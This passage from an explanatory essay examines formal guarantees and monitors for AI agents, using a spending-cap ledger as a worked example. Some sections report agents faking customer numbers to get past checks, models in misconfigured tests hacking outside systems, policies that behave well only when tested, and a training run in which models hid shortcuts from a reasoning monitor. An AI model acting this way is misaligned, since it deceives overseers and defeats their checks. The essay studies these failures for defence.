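The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can load small programs that filter network traffic or record what the machine is doing. They run inside the kernel, so a bad one could crash the machine or expose its data. Before loading one, the kernel's *eBPF verifier* follows the possible paths through it and tracks the range of values each variable can take, much as Astrée does. It rejects the program unless it can show that the program will finish and won't touch forbidden memory, and it gives up after examining a million instructions. Programmers sometimes have to rewrite harmless code to get it accepted.

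The verifier is part of the trusted base. In 2020 Manfred Paul exploited an error in its range calculations to take full control of a Linux computer at the Pwn2Own hacking contest.

Ethereum, which also runs programs that its users publish, limits their running time instead of predicting it. Whoever starts a program sets aside a fixed amount of *gas*, and every instruction uses some up, so a program with a million units of gas stops within about a million instructions. If the gas runs out, the program stops and the network undoes its changes but keeps the fee. Otherwise, a program that stops halfway might have taken a customer's money without delivering anything.

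A gate is useless if the program it controls can rewrite it. The operating-system kernel seL4 can prevent this by keeping programs on the same computer apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. The proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Researchers later proved that one program can change another's memory only if it has the right to do so, and that information can flow between programs only along permitted routes. These proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, and they don't cover secrets that leak through timing. A proof of this kind was practical only because seL4 is so small compared with a system like Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. The effort is less of an obstacle now that AI systems can write much longer proofs in days.

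### The payment agent's ledger

The company can now build a gate for its payment agent. A small program called the *ledger* holds the only key to the bank account, and the agent can only send it requests. The ledger stores the total paid, $p$, the total reserved, $r$, and a list of open reservations. Reservations are useful because the agent often has to place an order before it knows the exact price. The cap is $C = 10{,}000$ dollars, and the ledger ignores everything except these requests:

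- *Reserve* $x$. If $x > 0$ and $x \le C - p - r$, the ledger opens a reservation and adds $x$ to $r$.
- *Pay* $y$ from a reservation of $x$. If the reservation is open and $0 < y \le x$, the ledger closes it, subtracts $x$ from $r$ and adds $y$ to $p$. It saves these changes and then tells the bank to pay $y$.
- *Cancel* a reservation of $x$. If it is open, the ledger closes it and subtracts $x$ from $r$.

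The invariant is that the amount paid plus the amount reserved is at most the cap, $p + r \le C$, and that $r$ is the sum of the open reservations. It holds at the start, when both totals are zero. A successful reservation raises $p + r$ by $x$, which is at most the room left under the cap. A payment changes $p + r$ by $y - x$, which is never positive, and a cancellation lowers it by $x$. A refused request changes nothing. The invariant therefore holds after any number of requests, and since $r$ can't be negative, $p$ never exceeds $C$.

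Here is how the ledger handles an agent that keeps trying to get round the limit:

| Request | Answer | Paid | Reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve 6,000 | Accepted | 0 | 6,000 |
| Reserve 5,000 | Refused | 0 | 6,000 |
| Pay 5,500 from the first reservation | Accepted | 5,500 | 0 |
| Pay 500 more from the same reservation | Refused | 5,500 | 0 |
| Reserve −2,000 | Refused | 5,500 | 0 |
| Reserve 4,500 | Accepted | 5,500 | 4,500 |

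The proof covers every possible sequence of requests, so it holds however the agent chooses them. A more capable agent may find better bargains or commit cleverer frauds, but no sequence of requests can break the cap.

Each detail of the ledger's code helps protect the cap. The ledger rejects negative amounts because an agent could otherwise "reserve" −2,000 dollars to make room for more spending. It finishes one request before starting the next because, if it handled two at once, it might check both against the same 1,000 dollars of room and approve 800 for each. It compares $x$ with $C - p - r$, rather than $p + r + x$ with $C$, because a huge $x$ could make that sum overflow and come out negative. It also saves the new totals before it contacts the bank. If it crashes between the two steps, it has counted a payment that never happened, which may annoy a supplier but can't break the cap.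 If it contacted the bank first, a crash could leave a real payment uncounted.

The ledger is simpler than the car's decision module because it can always block a payment without changing the total, whereas a car that receives no command keeps moving. An agent that controls a furnace or a ventilator would need a proven backup controller as well as a gate.

The theorem covers only the ledger's own payments. Any claim that the agent can't spend money by another route, or escape the environment meant to contain it, depends on the environment model.

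### What a gate can and cannot enforce

In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a system's steps and stop it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor must also recognise a violation before it happens. For example, "never pay a supplier who then fails to deliver" is a safety property, but the monitor can't tell that a payment violates it until after the money is sent. A company could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as paying only after delivery.

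No monitor of this kind can make an agent pay every invoice, because it can't make the agent act. A more powerful ledger could enforce a deadline by paying approved invoices itself on day 30, provided enough money was left under the cap.

Secrets are also difficult because whether a program meets Pérez-Acle's confidentiality requirement depends on what it would have published with a different secret, and a monitor sees only what actually happens. The monitor can enforce a cruder rule, such as blocking all outgoing messages once the agent has read a secret file, but that would also stop many harmless ones.

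A gate also can't prevent harm that an agent does entirely through permitted actions. The ledger would let the agent send a fraudster 100 payments of 100 dollars each. Its guarantee still has some value, because the company can't lose more than 10,000 dollars from the account.

### Monitors for language-model agents

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents built on language models. It considers runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent proposes them, the most mature approach. One such system, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe executions by coding agents and took only milliseconds to check each rule. But these guarantees cover single steps or short stretches of a task. Methods that check whole plans in advance have so far handled only about 5 to 30 actions.

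The rules are often wrong if a language model writes them. In one test that Dantas and colleagues cite, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1 percent were grammatically valid, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2 percent of the time.

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't reliably lead to safe, finished work either. The main evidence comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models on airline bookings and shop orders for simulated customers. In one set-up, the same model also checked each proposed action against the company's rules. It intercepted up to 94 percent of rule-breaking actions, though elsewhere the paper describes this figure as the share of conversations in which it intervened. Yet in most settings, the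 agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and within the rules. They often invented customer numbers to get past identity checks. After a blocked action, they completed the task at most 21 percent of the time, and the checking at least doubled the text the models had to process.

Unlike the ledger, this checker was a language model that could be overridden. If it rejected three attempts in a row, the system carried out the third anyway. A proven gate would have stopped the violations it could detect, but the agents wouldn't have learned from it how to finish their tasks by permitted means. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from a single study in a narrow setting.

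The outcome also depends on what happens after a refusal. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that steers the model towards a permitted action as it writes, instead of just blocking the forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and task completion rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

Some monitors combine a language model with a formal proof. In an example from *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to book a trip to Paris for at most 800 dollars, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival. The agent spends 750 dollars, but the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on the 15th. The system extracts these facts from the agent's record, and a solver then proves that the agent kept to the budget but broke the date rule. When agents received this kind of feedback and tried again, their accuracy rose from 70.7 to 99.8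 percent over three rounds.

Ordinary code can read a price from a database field, but a language model has to judge other facts, such as whether a meal contains something the customer is allergic to. If the model misjudges one, the solver gives a valid proof of a false conclusion. The ledger doesn't have this weakness, because it uses only the amounts it has reserved and paid out itself.

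## What if the specification or the model of the environment is wrong?

The ledger never pays out more than 10,000 dollars, but the company can lose far more. If the agent accepts a five-year contract by email at 1,000 dollars a month, the company owes 60,000 dollars before the ledger has paid anything.

Every guarantee about a deployed system has the same logical form:

$$\text{environment model } E \text{ holds} \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{system meets specification } \varphi.$$

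If $E$ is false, the theorem is still true, but nobody can use it to predict what the system will do. A valid proof is also of little use if $\varphi$ leaves out something important, such as debts. As Dykstra notes, the proof also has to describe the system that is actually running.

The company's mistake could be in either $\varphi$ or $E$. If the specification was "the ledger pays out at most 10,000 dollars", it left out debts. If it was "the agent costs the company at most 10,000 dollars", the specification was fine, but the environment model wrongly assumed that only the ledger could commit the company's money. The company could announce that no contract is valid unless the ledger signs it. But in many countries a supplier can enforce a promise from anyone who appeared to have the authority to make it, so the guarantee would depend on how the courts treat AI agents.

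*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, puts the limit this way: a proof closes the gap between the specification and the code, but not the gap between the world and the specification. We can put a number on the part that stays open. If the proof allows a failure probability of at most $\delta$ when $E$ holds, then

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \delta + P(E \text{ is false}).$$

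If there is a 2 percent chance that the environment model is wrong, even a perfect proof can't guarantee a failure probability below 2 percent.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to state all of this openly. Under their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, an AI system comes with an environment model (which they call a "world model"), a specification, and a verifier that gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification within the model. Without an environment model, a verifier can check only conditions on inputs and outputs, such as "never requests a payment above 500 dollars". Whether the system meets a condition on outcomes, such as "never leaves the company unable to pay its staff", also depends on what happens after the request.

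They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Lowest level | Intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model | 0: assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the design | 3: experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
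| Specification | 0: none | 3: people write limited rules by hand | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: tests that would cover every input if they ran for ever | 10: a sound bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

For a strong guarantee, they require a verifier of at least level 8, which can quantify after a finite time how much it has left unchecked. The ledger's proof would reach level 10, and it needs a model of the bank and the hardware but not of the agent. The ledger's specification reaches only level 3, which is a large part of why the proof and the model were so easy.

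People are the hardest part of an environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours and proving the property for every behaviour in the set. This helps with the agent that might persuade the finance department to raise its limit. If the bank's software lets finance staff raise the limit to at most 50,000 dollars, the model can assume that they may do so at any time and for any reason. The resulting cap is five times the original, but it holds however persuasive the agent's emails are.

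### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to put these ideas into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. ARIA originally planned three areas of work. The first would build a language and a platform for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would use advanced AI to help experts build the models and to train systems that a verifier could check. The third would apply the results to real systems.

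Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised plan, explains that the original plan also sought a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", which would let an AI act only with a verified guarantee.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain most of the necessary abilities anyway, so ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the area's 18 million pounds to the tools. By May 2026, Ammann had become director and thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

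The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann would count it as a success if it produced credible demonstrations on important systems by then. ARIA lists some of the programme's theory projects as closed, including one at Edinburgh on how to represent models, and others as active, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. In September 2026, ARIA was still inviting applications for cybersecurity projects. The programme therefore provides little evidence so far about harder targets such as power grids and supply chains.

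Software is a good place to start, because people designed its rules and can write them down exactly. Ammann cites as a precedent the HACMS programme, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter.

### Does a guarantee need an accurate model?

Critics doubt that the method will work far beyond software. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats people worry about most involve bodies, minds and societies. Predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Simulating a body would also require data about its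 starting state, and a map of one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar objection to Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

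These examples are a convincing objection to any promise to prove that an arbitrary piece of DNA is harmless. But a commenter on Dickson's post points out that Dalrymple and colleagues suggested something narrower, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, which doesn't require a model of the human body. The guarantee doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

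Engineers also manage without exact models. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. Dickson would call that an estimate, not a guarantee. It becomes a guarantee only if the model errs on the safe side in every case that can occur, and designing that cautiously can be expensive.

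At 20 m/s, the braking car needed 25 metres to stop. If ice cuts its braking to a quarter of what the proof assumed, it needs 100 metres and crosses the line, even though the theorem is still correct. An engineer could assume ice at all times, but then the car would have to leave four times as much room on a dry road. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that self-driving cars monitor whether their assumptions still hold and switch to a backup with a smaller set of safety rules if they don't. This only helps if the monitor detects ice early enough.

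Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, people can build sufficiently accurate models of the world. This seems to me their weakest reply, because an attacker needs a model that is good enough for one plan, while a verifier needs one that covers everything the system might do. The AI's model may also exist only as network weights that nobody can interpret.

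Their better reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and an explicit model lets other people inspect those beliefs. Hatfield-Dodds responds that someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and would rather that effort went into analysing specific threats directly. An explicit model is clearly worthwhile for the ledger, because the company can write its assumptions on one page and check each of them, but nobody knows what a complete list of assumptions would include for a chatbot that advises millions of strangers.

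### Can anyone define harm?

Even with a perfect model of the world, someone would still have to write the specification. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone shows it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech.

The two sides mostly agree on this point. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world, and that people would still disagree about borderline cases. They consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because most kinds of data fit several sets of preferences equally well, however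 much data there is.

Defenders of this approach suggest choosing properties that are easier to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. In each case the formal condition is close to what people want, as it is for a spending limit. But any formal condition available today for "helpful and harmless advice" would be a rough substitute. Such a substitute can match people's judgement in ordinary cases and fail badly once a capable system optimises for it.

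Ammann's plan includes specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as harmful and how much risk is acceptable, and the people affected may disagree. ARIA is therefore also funding research on how groups can settle these questions.

### How much of the danger do proofs remove?

The remaining objection is that proofs deal with the easy part of the problem. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of that risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

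Software bugs are a large part of the danger for a server that attackers can reach only over the internet, and proofs can remove whole classes of these bugs. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but says such software can't replace work on the safety of AI itself, because hand-written rules won't match machine learning at the tasks it does best.

Defenders can also extend a proof downwards through the layers of a computer. Suppose one theorem shows that a program is safe if the processor follows its instruction manual, and another shows that the chip's design follows the manual:

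$$\text{design} \Rightarrow \text{manual}, \qquad \text{manual} \Rightarrow \text{safe program}, \qquad \text{so}\quad \text{design} \Rightarrow \text{safe program}.$$

If the proofs extend down to the chip's design, the verifier no longer has to assume that the processor follows the manual, only that the factory built the chip as designed. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one specialist used multiple AI agents to produce proofs at several layers, from an application down to the chip. It doesn't claim that other researchers would get the same results.

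This process has to stop at the physical chip. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They would like proofs to extend to sensors and tamper-resistant chips, but those proofs would depend on a model of physics and on measurements of the actual devices.

Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, without hidden changes or manufacturing defects, and concludes that guaranteeing this would need intensive, continuous inspection. Ammann accepts that this is an open problem. The problem is easier for software, since a buyer can compare a program bit by bit with the one in the proof, but someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't do that. Even an interactive proof that an answer came from a particular model wouldn't show that the company's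 other systems match their descriptions.

### Putting numbers on doubt

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to many of these objections that a guarantee can take account of the model's uncertainty. Suppose a company wants to bound the chance that its purchasing agent lets a factory run out of parts. It has three models of how suppliers behave and reserves 1 percent for the possibility that all three are wrong:

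| Model | Probability that it is right | Proven bound on failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers deliver on time | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Occasional delays | 30% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Frequent delays | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| None of these | 1% | 100% | 1% |

The overall bound is 1.21 percent. If the company doesn't trust its probabilities, it can use the worst of the three proven bounds, 2 percent, which holds as long as one of the models is right.

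Better proofs would barely help the company, since more than four fifths of the bound comes from the last row. It should instead look for a situation that none of its models covers, such as a port closure. But the 1 percent is a guess. If the right figure is 10 percent, the bound is above 10 percent, and no theorem can determine which figure is right. A company with a long record of how often its past models failed has some basis for the number, but nobody has such a record for the effects of an AI more capable than any before it.

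### The isolation failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, an assumption that looked much easier to check turned out to be false: that AI systems being tested could not reach other organisations' computers. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) recounts that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases involving its Claude models. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

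The argument for running such a test is the one Alfonseca and colleagues made for isolated computations, that a model can't harm a real system it can't reach. That argument is valid, but its assumption that the model was isolated turned out to be false.

Both sides can cite these cases. They suggest that critics are right to distrust even short lists of assumptions, because the false assumption concerned a computer network that people had built and could inspect, not a virus or a human mind. But the failures don't refute any theorem, and a verifier can establish isolation, which is a coarse property, without understanding the AI inside.

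The testers also lost a second safeguard, the restraint a model might show if it knew it was connected to real systems. If isolation fails in one test in 100 and the model's restraint independently fails one time in 100, both fail in one test in 10,000. But if the testers tell the model that nothing around it is real, its restraint may fail half the time, and both would then fail in one test in 200. This doesn't fully excuse the models, which Anthropic judged had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

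Testers can monitor this assumption too. A separate program in the test environment can repeatedly try to reach an outside address that the testers own, and stop the test if it succeeds. The program can't prove isolation, because another route may be open, but it would catch a simple misconfiguration.

Hardware can provide a stronger guarantee. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings designed to protect AI models from foreign governments. They combine formal methods with strict partitions and *data diodes*, devices that let data through in only one direction. If every connection to the outside is a diode that points inwards, a wrong software setting can't let data out, though the verifier still has to make sure nobody has added another cable.

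### Checking a specification that a stronger AI wrote

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs well before it could help much with models and specifications. Anthropic has since reported that AI proved security properties of 123 software libraries, but specifications remain a weak point. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that AI agents tend to weaken the statement they have to prove, or add unsound assumptions, if that lets them complete the proof. Human experts had to audit the definitions and theorem statements.

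Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, suggests that a proof checker should check the answer and people should check the question. Checking the question can be difficult if a more capable AI wrote it, but people can do so in other ways besides reading it.

One option is to test the specification. Suppose a company asks for a guarantee that its agent never spends more than 10,000 dollars in total, and an AI formalizes this as "every payment is at most 10,000 dollars". The company can try the specification on a record with two payments of 6,000 dollars. The specification wrongly accepts the record, which reveals the mistake without anyone having to read formal language. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends also generating such tests automatically. A program could produce thousands of random payment records, add up the payments in each, and check that the specification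 accepts only the records with totals of at most 10,000 dollars and rejects the rest.

The company can also test the specification by damaging the system on purpose. If it removes the ledger's check for negative amounts and the AI can still prove that the ledger meets the specification, then either the check was unnecessary or the specification is missing something.

Another option is to have several AI systems write the specification independently. Suppose the rule is "at most 10,000 dollars a month", and one AI interprets this as a calendar month while another interprets it as any period of 30 days. A solver can search for a record that the two versions judge differently, such as 9,000 dollars on 31 January and 9,000 on 1 February. A manager who can't read either version can say whether that should be allowed. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose using AI to find such cases.

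If nobody can settle which version is right, the company can require both. With environment models it should do the opposite and assume only that one of them is right:

$$(E_1 \lor E_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; (\varphi_1 \land \varphi_2).$$

This guarantee protects the company if at least one of the models and at least one of the specifications is correct. But it restricts the agent more, so in this example the agent couldn't make the second payment. The approach fails if all the versions share an error. For example, two copies of one AI that start from the same sentence about spending may both leave out contracts. It would be better to give one copy the company's spending policy and the other a list of the company's past losses.

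It also helps to limit how much people must read. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes an AI system that designs protocols for keeping several computers in agreement. Experts define the safety properties in advance, and the AI writes a formal model of each new protocol and proves that the model satisfies these properties. Researchers still have to check by hand that the model matches the intended protocol. But they check the shared definitions only once. After that, they read only what is specific to each new protocol.

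ARIA is funding tools that point out edge cases and hidden assumptions to human reviewers. A verifier can also refuse any specification it doesn't understand, just as it can refuse a program it can't prove safe. The AI might then have to offer a rule like "the agent signs no contracts and has no access to email" instead of forty pages about which contracts are acceptable. The company would lose some convenience, but its managers could understand the rule.

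These checks compare a specification with what somebody already has in mind, so they can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. A stronger AI can help by suggesting ways the company might lose money despite the proof. It might point out that an emailed promise can be binding, and a lawyer can confirm this without trusting the AI. But the lawyer can't confirm that the AI's list of dangers is complete, and an AI that has learned to get its proofs accepted may leave out a scenario that would lead the company to reject them.

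## Does a guarantee survive a system that searches for exceptions to it?

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that could see individual molecules. Suppose this being, known as *Maxwell's demon*, sits at a small door in a wall across the middle of the engineer's tank of nitrogen. It opens the door when a molecule approaches from the right and keeps it shut when one approaches from the left. Eventually all the gas is in the left half, where the pressure has doubled from about 40 bar to nearly 80. The tank can withstand only 60 bar, so it bursts.

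The engineer had relied on the second law of thermodynamics, which in its everyday form implies that a gas doesn't gather in one half of a container unless something does work on it. Nearly all arrangements of molecules behave this way when nobody exploits their details. The demon exploits those details and seems to break the law without supplying any energy.

### Counting the demon as part of the system

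In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to one molecule in a box. An agent slides a partition into the middle, finds out which half the molecule is in, and lets the molecule push the partition into the empty half. This yields up to $kT\ln 2$ of work, where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 330 kelvin, that is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Szilard concluded that obtaining the information must offset this gain.

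In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of memory releases at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat. In 1982 Charles Bennett argued that the agent can make its measurement without releasing heat, but must erase its memory before it can start again. The erasure uses at least as much work as the molecule supplied.

The underlying reason is that the laws of mechanics are reversible, so two different states never turn into the same state. If a molecule could have been in either half and is now certain to be in the left one, a record of where it came from must survive somewhere else, such as in the demon's memory. $N$ molecules can be distributed between two halves in $2^N$ ways, so the demon needs room for $N$ bits. For the tank, that is about $4 \times 10^{25}$ bits, or 5 trillion terabytes. A demon with one blank terabyte and no source of power can do at most 25 billionths of a joule of work on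 the gas, but doubling the pressure takes 136,000 joules.

The corrected law therefore covers the total *entropy* of the gas, the demon's memory and the surroundings, which doesn't fall, apart from tiny fluctuations. Entropy measures how many detailed arrangements fit the large-scale description. The law holds whatever strategy the demon uses, just as the limit on the pendulum's energy held whatever program controlled the motor. Blank memory is the demon's limited resource, as the battery was the motor's.

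The philosophers John Earman and John Norton have objected that arguments like Landauer's assume the second law applies to the demon, and so can't prove that it does. The counting argument is based on reversibility instead, but it has to assume that the demon starts with no information about the molecules. A demon that started with a list of their positions could do more.

A coarse law about a passive system can fail once an optimiser inside the system selects among the details the law leaves out. To cover the optimiser, the law has to count it as part of the system, including its memory, its energy and the information it already has.

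### Typical behaviour and every behaviour

Let $x$ stand for the details that a coarse description ignores, and $D$ for the way they normally vary. These are two different guarantees:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,x \text{ causes a failure}\,] \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{no } x \text{ causes a failure}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is tiny and $x$ is random, the difference hardly matters. It matters a great deal if someone can choose $x$.

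Suppose a program that screens invoices has a flaw that makes it approve any invoice with one particular nine-digit reference number. If reference numbers were random and the company received 10,000 invoices a year, it would expect one failure in 100,000 years. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion random tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a billion. But a dishonest supplier with a copy of the program could try all billion numbers in under 12 days, at 1,000 per second. If the supplier could tell from the program's running time whether a guess was too high or too low, 30 guesses would be enough.

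We can measure this advantage in bits. If a random input triggers the flaw with probability $\varepsilon$, then someone who has learned $b$ bits about where the flaw is can trigger it in one attempt with probability

$$p \le 2^{b}\,\varepsilon.$$

Reliably exploiting a flaw in one input in a billion therefore takes about 30 bits. Likewise, all $N$ molecules would be in the left half of the tank by chance with probability $2^{-N}$, so the demon needs $N$ bits to make this certain. $N is so large that no real demon could do it, but 30 bits fit into four characters of text.

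Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small programming language. Every program that ever performed the forbidden action did so by the sixth step, so an 8-step test judged all of them correctly. An adversary limited to these programs therefore cannot beat the test. A longer program can beat it by counting steps until the test is over and then performing the action, or by running the verifier on itself and doing the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

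A probabilistic guarantee can still hold against every strategy if the verifier supplies the randomness. Freivalds' test of a matrix product works this way, and so can an audit. Suppose an auditor picks 1 percent of a year's payments at random, after the agent can no longer change the records, and recognises any false payment among them. If 300 of the year's payments are false, the auditor has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, whichever payments the agent falsified. The guarantee fails if the agent can predict which payments the auditor will pick.

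### Two policies that pass the same tests

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can read the program it judges. Testers who can only watch a system's behaviour face an additional problem, which Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states as a theorem. An agent's policy is the probability $\pi(a \mid h, z)$ that it takes action $a$, given the history $h$ of the interaction and any other signals $z$ it can observe. The theorem makes these assumptions:

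- The testers observe only a finite set of histories.
- A policy may depend on signals that are correlated with being tested.
- Two possible policies agree on every tested history, for every signal that can occur in a test, but differ elsewhere.

One policy might be aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend everywhere, and the other might not. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the testers' choices and the agent's choices. Both policies assign the same probabilities to the agent's choices, so every record is equally likely under either policy. No rule that uses only the records can identify which policy produced them more reliably than guessing.

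The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro writes that the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result". The theorem shows that a misaligned policy can have a clean record, but not how likely training is to produce such a policy. Someone with independent reasons to think such policies are rare can still learn a lot from tests.

In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, agents on a grid must reach a goal without touching lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but appear only half the time in real use. The first agent avoids lava everywhere. The second relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. The third tries to minimise its number of steps, and takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails but a risky shortcut through the lava otherwise. All three pass every test, so the testers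 can't tell competence from reliance on the guardrails or from behaviour that depends on the test.

Testers can limit the problem by making tests resemble real use. Let $R$ record whether the agent is in a test or in use, with equal probability, and let $I(Z;R)$ be the information that the agent's observations carry about $R$, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Santos-Grueiro shows that

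$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)},$$

where $V$ is the largest difference between the probability of any kind of action in tests and in use. For the guardrails, the information is 0.216 nats, which gives a bound of 0.66. The third agent's true difference is 0.5, because it never takes the shortcut in tests and takes it half the time in use.

If an agent's observations carry no information about whether it is being tested, it has to act the same way in tests and in use. But when some information leaks, the bound on how much its behavior can differ is too loose for rare disasters. To ensure that the probability of a harmful action is at most one in a million higher in use than in tests, testers would have to keep the information below $5 \times 10^{-13}$ nats. An agent that can read the date may already have far more than that, and an agent that behaves well until a certain day will pass every test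 before that day.

Such policies are not hard to create. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning on examples to make a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behave differently when the prompt only implied one. Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, a model can contain hidden behaviours that no feasible amount of testing will find.

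### An indicator that training acts on

Training can act as a search for exceptions to a guarantee, even if the AI itself isn't looking for them. It adjusts the model's weights in whatever direction raises the model's score, which can produce ways of scoring well that nobody intended.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. When they take a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem, they often mention it in this reasoning, so developers can use the reasoning as a warning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), and concern a small run that was not part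 of any production model.

The model used words related to shortcuts 61 percent less often, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A monitor that only counted mentions would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was probably getting worse. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

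To see how a penalty can do this, suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 6 points on average, a shortcut earns 10, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 8:

| Behaviour | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 6 | 6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 10 | 2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 10 | 10 |

Without a penalty on the shortcuts it mentions, the model gains nothing by hiding them, so its habit of mentioning them can survive training. The penalty makes hiding a shortcut worth 8 points, and a larger penalty would make hiding worth more. To make honesty the best choice, the developers would also have to penalize unmentioned shortcuts, which would require another way to detect them.

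The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. An indicator can stay correlated with a property for years because nothing changes one without the other. But training that rewards a change in the indicator tends to find the easiest way to produce that change, which may leave the property as it was.

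Dragan and Popa use the case to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy helps keep the warning useful, but it can't make the warning a guarantee. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

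Developers can also put pressure on an indicator without training on it. Suppose one trained version in 1,000 takes shortcuts that the indicator never detects. If a company trains 20 versions and releases the one with the fewest warnings, its chance of releasing such a version rises from 0.1 to about 2 percent. This pressure is much weaker than that from thousands of training steps, but it grows each time the company discards a version and trains another.

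### Trusting a successor

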